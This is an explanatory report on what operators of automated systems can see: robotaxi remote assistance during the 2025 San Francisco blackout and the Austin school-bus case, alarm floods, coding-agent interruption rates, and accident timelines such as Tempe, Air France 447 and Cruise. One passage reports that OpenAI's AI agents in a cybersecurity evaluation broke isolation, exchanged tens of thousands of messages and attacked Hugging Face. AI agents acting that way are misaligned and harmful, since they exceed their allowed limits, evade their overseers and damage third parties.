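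The participants also differ from many operators. The airline and instructor pilots had relevant training, but both of Ayoub and colleagues' experiments used university students, and Liu and colleagues recruited participants online. Fukuchi and Yamada excluded 99 of their first 250 crowdworkers for failing questions about the task. Students may learn a new display quickly, but they don't answer to an employer, have passengers at risk or bring habits from earlier equipment.

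Most sessions lasted between 20 minutes and a little over an hour, too short to show whether people keep using a display. The drivers in the fog experiment already found the heartbeat tiring to monitor. Kunze and colleagues cite other research in which people who watched a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it, and suggest moving the information to the edge of the driver's vision. An operator on an eight-hour shift would have even more reason to stop checking, so a confidence display for that job should draw attention when the reading changes and need little attention otherwise.

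## Requests for help and alarms in deployed systems

Commercial services work differently from those experiments. Remote assistants at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, do not follow any car continuously. They answer requests for help as they arrive, usually from a different car each time. Most evidence about such services comes from the companies themselves, but city officials and federal investigators also became involved after two incidents in the winter of 2025–26. Remote assistants responded too late in the San Francisco incident and gave a wrong answer in the Austin one.

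### From uncertainty to a question

In early 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey, among them Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. According to Waymo's letter, when the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which goes to an available assistant with the right certification. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software then decides whether to use the answer, and the assistant returns to the pool.

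The letters do not give the rules that trigger a request. These rules could resemble the prediction-set method described earlier, in which the system asks for help when more than one action remains plausible.

The assistant's screen varies by company. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car senses and see its planned actions. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. Motional's assistants can see through the exterior cameras and sensors but have no view of the cabin. These displays cover the car's state and next action, but none of the seven letters mentions a confidence figure.

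Most of the companies give assistants no way to drive the cars. Tesla's assistants can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

Assistants also handle emergencies. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

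Some requests add much more to the operator's workload than others. Waymo's letter says the company's software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A slow answer to those requests does no harm. But at some dark traffic signals the car waits until somebody replies, so a slow answer leaves it stopped in the road.

### What the companies disclose about staffing and delay

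Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some of the vehicles would have been parked or charging.

Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. If each answered one request a minute without pause, they could answer at most 1.8 requests per ride. The true number is probably far lower, but Waymo has not published it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and May Mobility added that such numbers can't be compared between companies.

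The companies were more open about latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and assistant. The table combines the Senate report's figures with the working hours in the letters.

| Company | One-way latency | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
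| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Not given |

The Senate report treats the variation as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A few hundred milliseconds make little difference when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer. The total time from request to answer, including the wait for a free assistant, matters more, and Waymo says only that it averages "a matter of seconds".

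An average can also hide the waits that cause trouble. If 1,000 requests take 5 seconds each and another ten take 10 minutes each, the average is about 11 seconds. A regulator would learn more from the longest waits and from how many cars were blocking a lane during those waits.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator this account of the day:

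| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and for some hours the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park cars or recall them |

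The software handled most of the intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than 5,400 crossings without such a stop.

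Waymo's cars had a high success rate per crossing, but those that stopped held up the traffic behind them. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials reported that at least three Waymo vehicles had hindered emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo had declined to speculate about emergency crews' experience and had mentioned only two cars that those crews had moved.

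SFCTA describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo says were in the area. SFCTA's figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. The two accounts agree better on recoveries. Waymo says that more than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 for manual retrieval. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

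At the hearing Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had delayed both its assistants and its hotline for emergency crews. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response. The company would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had for the size of its fleet, or when it would increase capacity. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from too few assistants and how much from the way Waymo handled the queue.

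In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that how Waymo handled requests for help during the blackout may have mattered. He calls this explanation speculation, but he had seen other companies manage excess requests poorly. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering the oldest request first may achieve nothing, because that car cannot move until the one in front does.

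### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose a robotaxi company has forty remote assistants on duty, each of whom can clear 60 requests an hour, for a total of 2,400. Demand is normally 1,000 requests an hour, so the assistants are free more than half the time and a car seldom waits.

Then a blackout raises demand to 3,000 requests an hour. The assistants can clear 2,400 an hour, so after 30 minutes 300 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 7.5 minutes.

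| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 550 | 13.75 minutes |

Demand is only 25% above capacity, yet within eight minutes every new request leads to a two-minute stop. This can happen even if all forty assistants work quickly and accurately throughout. Each assistant notices little change, except that the next request always arrives immediately.

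The company's usual figures do not show this. If an average of 1,000 requests an hour arise independently, the hourly count has a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). An hour with 1,100 requests would then be rare, and one with 3,000 would be practically impossible. But the requests are independent only when their causes are, as with a delivery van in one street and a burst pipe in another.

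A blackout gives many cars the same reason to request help. Suppose the company's 2,000 cars each cross 12 signals an hour, which makes 24,000 crossings. If a third of the signals go dark and a quarter of the crossings at dark signals prompt a request, the assistants receive 2,000 extra requests an hour. Even though each car is behaving as designed, a threshold that produces a sensible number of requests when engineers test one car can overwhelm the assistants when the whole fleet reaches it at once.

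The same event can also make each request slower to answer. At an unlit junction after dark, an assistant might need 90 seconds instead of 60. Capacity then falls to 1,600 requests an hour, and after 30 minutes 700 are waiting and a new one waits 26 minutes for an assistant. To keep up, the company would need 75 assistants, although 17 could handle its average demand.

Keeping 75 people on duty for a rare blackout would be expensive, so reducing the number of requests is usually better. If software that accounts for the blackout removes half of the extra requests, demand falls to 2,000 an hour and 40 assistants can clear a backlog of 300 in 45 minutes. Waymo has adopted this approach and can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of confirmation requests.

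It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. Each assistant sees only one junction at a time, so the alert gives fleet supervisors a wider view. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides. A fleet display showing how many requests were waiting, how old the oldest was and their most common cause could have shortened that interval. According to its letter, Zoox also tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre.

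### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has published a preliminary account of the Austin incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, which under Texas law requires drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

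An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody was hit.

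The car had stopped and sent the assistant a relevant question, so the procedure worked until the assistant answered. The NTSB has not yet established why the answer was wrong. Its preliminary account doesn't describe the images on the assistant's screen or give the time between question and answer.

The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would at least have shown which fact the assistant got wrong. The prompt, as quoted, also left out what the car would do after each answer. An assistant who read "If you answer No, the car will drive past" might have looked again.

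The Senate report says that the Austin incident casts doubt on a claim all the companies make, that their software will reject unsafe advice. The claim is probably sounder when the car can check the advice with its sensors, as when an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist. If the car asks for a fact because its own judgement is uncertain, it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

The Senate report raises the question of whether the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or saw outdated information because of high latency. Both questions stem from concern about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half the total and hold local licences. But this assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus was stationary, so delay is an unlikely explanation unless the connection had failed badly.

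### Where the inquiries stand

The Austin incident was one of a series, and remote assistants may not have been involved in the others. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 cases in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a software defect that could cause cars stopped or stopping for a school bus to set off again before its signals were off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and move it to clear the road.

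Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. So a car with the update could still pass a school bus, in this case after a human error. Correcting how the software determines when to yield would not prevent an assistant from giving it wrong information.

In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations in Austin since the update. The number evidently grew, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said in the same article that it had made significant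 improvements and had received no citations since March.

A lack of citations is weaker evidence than it seems, because only violations that someone sees can lead to citations. Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. School holidays also reduce the number of encounters. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record around school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo says its record is better than theirs, but its statement didn't include a rate that others could check.

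The NTSB's investigation is still open. CBS News reported in January that it could take 12 to 14 months, so it may end in early 2027. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them, whereas an NHTSA investigation can lead to another recall. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing legislation covering where remote assistants work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. A rule that required companies to report waiting times and wrong answers would address what happened in San Francisco and Austin more directly than a limit on latency.

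### Alarm floods in process plants

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have dealt for decades with alarm floods, in which one fault sets off many alarms. When a compressor trips, pressures, flows and temperatures across the plant leave their normal ranges, and each can set off its own alarm. The operator receives dozens of alarms, and the one that identifies the cause may already have scrolled off the screen.

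Two documents set widely used targets for how many alarms one operator should receive: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as acceptable. ISA-18.2 gives about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

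Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. Iman Izadi and colleagues published a cross-industry comparison in 2009:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

At 2,000 alarms a day, one arrives every 43 seconds, and at the peak for power stations, one arrives about every 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for operators to read them. The figures show that publishing a target has little effect unless somebody redesigns the alarms. They do not establish how many plants meet the targets today, because they are old and companies with alarm problems may have been more likely to measure them.

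Alarm targets for plant operators do not transfer directly to remote assistance. A plant operator may have to diagnose a fault after a single alarm, while a robotaxi assistant often answers a narrow question in seconds. A plant can also keep running while an alarm waits, whereas some robotaxi requests hold up the car. But the definition of an alarm flood is useful for any service because it measures one person's load over a short period instead of averaging it over a day.

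Plant engineers reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that require no action and suppressing those that follow predictably from a known event. If a pump has stopped, the operator does not need a separate low-flow alarm from every pipe it feeds. Waymo's blackout marking follows the same logic. Suppression carries a risk, however, because an expected alarm can also have an unexpected cause, such as a burst in one of those pipes. In San Francisco, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that no longer requests help with dark signals has to recognise an officer by itself.

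### When coding agents stop to ask

AI software agents also ask people questions, and users can interrupt them at any time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, gives figures on both for its coding agent, Claude Code. The figures count turns, where a turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent carry out every action without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This kind of supervision depends much more on a readable display, because the agent no longer pauses for their approval.

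On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction that the agent had not asked for, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

A system can also ask for permission too often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. Many of those actions were presumably harmless, but people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. The laboratory findings on false alarms suggest the same danger.

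Anthropic's figures come from far more real sessions than any laboratory experiment could match. But the company sells the product, holds the logs and used its own model to classify why the agent stopped. A low interruption rate could mean that the agent was working well or that nobody was watching. The figures also omit cases where the agent should have asked but did not, just as Waymo's request counts would omit situations its software confidently misjudged.

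Independent evidence suggests that such cases could be common, at least for weaker models. The small models that Lin and colleagues tested on household tasks were still highly confident when they made their first mistake, so an agent that asks for help only when its stated confidence is low would usually have continued without asking. Those models are much smaller than the one behind Claude Code, so the result does not establish Claude Code's error rate. To measure that rate, independent reviewers would need a random sample of sessions, including those in which the agent never asked for help and the user never interrupted.

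## What operators could see in investigated accidents

Accident investigators can often establish that a system's data contained a warning sign its operator never saw, because they can obtain the system's internal records and compare them with what people saw and heard. Company logs rarely show this. In most of the five cases below, which date from 2003 to 2026, information that could have prompted the right person to act was in a computer or known to colleagues, but it reached that person late, in a misleading form or not at all.

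### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a second-by-second record from the car's computers.

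| Seconds before impact | What the software held | What the operator received |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No alert |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, stationary | No alert |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane | No alert |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | No alert |
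| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it | No alert |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; an emergency; the software suppresses braking for one second | No alert |
| 0.2 | Still an emergency; the software plans a gradual slowdown | A sound |

The car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian when the alert sounded. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

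The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it stopped using those positions whenever the class changed. It also treated every unknown object as stationary. The pedestrian was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

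The lost time left the car too little room to stop within the 7 m/s² braking limit Uber had set for its software. When the software first detected the pedestrian, she was about 108 metres ahead, and the car could have stopped by slowing at 1.8 m/s², about a quarter of that limit. When the software recognised the emergency, she was about 22 metres ahead, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop even at the limit.

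Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber could have suppressed the braking and still sounded an alert, since a needless beep does less harm than a needless emergency stop. But an alert at that point, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late. In the fog experiment described earlier, drivers whose display had already warned them still took about two seconds to steer or brake.

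The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

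A better display might not have helped this operator. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a system that usually works.

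The tablet in front of the operator displayed the route and the car's movement. For the last 19 minutes it presented nothing that required a response, and nothing on it would have drawn her attention back to the road. The car gave her no signal that distinguished a clear road from an object ahead that it could not classify.

Uber later removed the suppression and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. Uber said this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

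### Air France 447, 2009: a stall warning that rewarded the wrong action

An Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

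An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time (UTC) | What the computers held | What the pilots saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Several measured speeds have dropped suddenly; automatic stall protection is lost | Autopilot disconnection warning; no message that the speeds disagree |
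| 02:10:10 | Angle of attack briefly above the warning threshold | A short stall warning |
| 02:10:51 | Angle of attack above the threshold and rising | A continuous stall warning |
| About 02:11:45 | Measured speeds too low, so angle of attack counts as invalid | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
| About 02:12:20 | Nose lower, speeds and angle of attack valid again | The stall warning returns |
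| 02:14:28 | Recording ends | |

The warning stopped because of a rule intended to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The rule is sensible for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, but this one was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the stall itself had brought the measured speeds below 60 knots.

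The rule reversed the feedback to the pilot. When he correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, and when he raised the nose, the warning stopped. The BEA found that he responded to the returning warning by raising the nose at least twice.

The silencing of the stall warning did not cause the stall, however. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot had mentioned it. The captain came back to the cockpit at about the time it stopped, and the BEA considered that it was doubtless too late by then to regain control.

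The crew's best chance had come in the first minute, but the display did not show the most useful fact, which was that the measured speeds disagreed. A check in the flight control computers, designed to detect blocked speed probes, triggered almost at once, but the pilots saw only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight protections. The message screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

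Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the fault produced no messages, so they had not practised with a long list of messages like the one they now faced.

The flight director, a pair of green bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, may also have encouraged the pilot to keep climbing. The bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable and came back by themselves when enough data were valid, which implied that their guidance was sound again. But their mode had changed from holding altitude to climbing, and only a mode label showed the change. For nearly all of the 54-second stall warning, the bars were set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought the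 bars had likely influenced the pilot.

The other co-pilot tried to fix the display by switching the flying pilot's screen to a different source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a wrong speed on the screen for longer. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, which may have made the stall warning harder to pick out.

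### The same flight on a controller's screen

An air traffic controller's screen in Senegal showed the flight continuing normally after it had crashed. The crew had tried three times to set up a data link that would report the aircraft's position. The first two attempts failed because the system in Dakar had no flight plan for the aircraft. The Dakar controller then created one by hand, but the third attempt failed because that plan lacked the aircraft's complete registration. Without position reports, the software moved a symbol along the planned route, which the BEA calls a virtual flight.

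The display showed a green square when a controller had accepted a flight plan and a solid triangle when an aircraft was transmitting its position. But the system was still on trial, and not all the controllers on duty had been trained to use it. At 02:47, more than half an hour after the crash, the Dakar controller gave colleagues in Cape Verde an estimated time for the flight to leave his airspace. The flight's green square was still moving across the screen at 03:41.

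Radio contact over that part of the Atlantic was often poor, so nobody found the silence alarming. Controllers in neighbouring centres each expected somebody else to call if the aircraft failed to appear. The first formal alert went out at 08:22, about six hours after the crew should have made contact.

The BEA and the system's designer later simulated the flight with a working data link. The Dakar controller would have received an altitude-change message at 02:10 and a warning at 02:17. Neither would have saved the aircraft, but the search could have started hours earlier.

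### The 2003 blackout: alarms that stopped without notice

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and affected about 50 million people. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that two computer failures had left people unaware of the grid's condition. One was at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron. The other was at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across a wider region.

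| Time (EDT) | What was happening | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops producing usable results because it lacks the status of a failed line | An analyst finds the fault, but forgets to restart the automatic runs |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Alarms stop arriving, with no notice that the software has failed |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips | No alarm |
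| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines trip | No alarms |
| About 15:42 | | FirstEnergy's operators realise that their system is not updating properly |
| About 16:06 | Another line trips and the failures begin to cascade | |

The operators had other evidence. People at neighbouring organisations telephoned to report disturbances, but the operators checked their control system, found no matching alarms, and discounted the reports. Their screens also slowed. Pages that normally refreshed within a few seconds could take almost a minute.

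When the servers behind FirstEnergy's control system failed, the company's computer support staff received automatic pages and restarted the servers. The operators, who relied on the system's alarms, could not see the failure. The support staff did not tell them that the alarms had been affected or ask whether alarms were arriving again.

MISO's estimator, which covered the whole regional grid, could have provided an independent check, but it did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

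Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act, though they might not have taken it. The three lines failed because they sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back. The task force concluded that by about 15:46, the only way to avert the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. It added that even this might have come too late.

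### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023: a collision of the wrong type

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how the company had responded, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to examine the taxi. Cruise published their reports in January 2024.

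Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to respond by pulling over, which can be sensible after a minor side impact. One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

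Remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging, because it was over within seconds. The first short video clips they received ended before the car pulled over, so the clips showed only that it had braked and stopped. Anyone who took them for the whole event would have concluded that the car had responded well, and Cruise's early statements to the press described it that way.

Cruise staff had the full video before the company met city, state and federal officials on the morning of 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior managers, knew by then that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives tried to play the video instead of describing the dragging aloud, but a poor internet connection interfered with playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

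Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and misjudgement and did not find that the company set out to deceive regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that finding deserves more caution than the chronology, which rests largely on messages and recordings. The remote staff's mistaken first impression and the failure to inform officials need different remedies. A more complete clip would have corrected the staff's impression, but the executives already had the full video, and the officials needed someone to tell them what it showed.

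### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In the most recent case, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

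METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators could reconstruct this because detailed records of the agents' messages, actions and reasoning had survived. Yet OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, four days after the victim had made it public.

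### How late the information came

| Case | What the responsible people did not know | When they found out |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software had recognised an emergency | 1 second later, with 0.2 seconds left |
| Air France 447 | The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed | No message ever reported it |
| 2003 blackout | The alarm software had stopped | About 88 minutes later, with 24 minutes left |
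| Cruise | The car had dragged the pedestrian | Hours later |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | A week after the attack ended |

In Tempe and on Air France 447, software handled a disagreement between readings without reporting it. Uber's software replaced one object classification with another, and the Airbus computers stopped relying on the airspeed readings. A machine that has to keep operating needs a rule for handling such disagreements, but applying it silently hides from operators a sign that something is unusual. A display could report the disagreement with a message such as "airspeeds disagree" or "object ahead, type uncertain".

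The airspeed message is easier to justify, because airspeed readings rarely disagree in cruise and there is an established procedure for when they do. A message about uncertain objects would help only if the system seldom reclassified objects on ordinary drives. The alarm studies suggest that operators would soon stop reading a message that appeared every few minutes.

Silence was misleading because it could mean either that nothing was wrong or that the alarm wasn't working. FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, when the alarm software had stopped. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped because its input was invalid, but the cockpit sounded the same as it would have after a recovery. A separate "stall warning unavailable" indication would have distinguished the two. An alarm screen can show when it last processed a signal, so that operators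 can tell whether the software is still running.

Other displays misled viewers because they looked complete when they were out of date or showed only part of an event. The symbol on the Dakar controller's display kept moving although no position reports were arriving. Cruise's first clips were accurate but ended too soon. A label such as "predicted position, no contact" or "clip ends before the vehicle's final stop" would have prompted the viewer to look for more. The software could have checked the facts behind both labels at the time.

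### Hindsight and the missing comparisons

The Tempe timeline measures time back from an impact that nobody in the car knew was coming. For the first four seconds, the software predicted that the object it had detected would stay out of the car's path, and a car passes many such objects on any drive. Investigators know this one mattered because they know how the trip ended. To find out whether uncertainty about an object's class is a useful warning sign, researchers would need the same records from trips that ended safely. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, but the published timeline covers only the fatal trip.

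The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way, and studied other flights that had lost reliable airspeed readings. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning found it surprising or irrelevant, and they did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. None of those flights strayed far from its path.

Other crews also disbelieved the stall warning, so its design was a general weakness and not just a problem for two confused pilots. But the other aircraft did not crash, so disbelief alone does not explain the loss of Air France 447. That flight differed in the large and persistent nose-up inputs that followed. The BEA offers several possible explanations for them, including a wish to climb above the clouds and mental overload from the emergency. The recordings do not show which is right, because they capture what the pilots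 said and did but not what they believed.

What the pilots saw is partly uncertain. The flight recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not those on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying. The BEA had to work out a range of possible readings for that display from other data.

Video and operators' accounts can also mislead investigators. In the Tempe recordings, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. When NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night, they found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the recording. The operator said she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

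Investigators also seldom study displays that worked, because when an operator reads a clear warning and stops the system in time, there is no accident to investigate. Near misses can supply some of the missing cases if people report them. Air France pilots filed nine safety reports of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of them mentioned a stall warning. The airline found six more incidents when it searched its recorded flight data after the accident.

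## Recording and laying out event timelines

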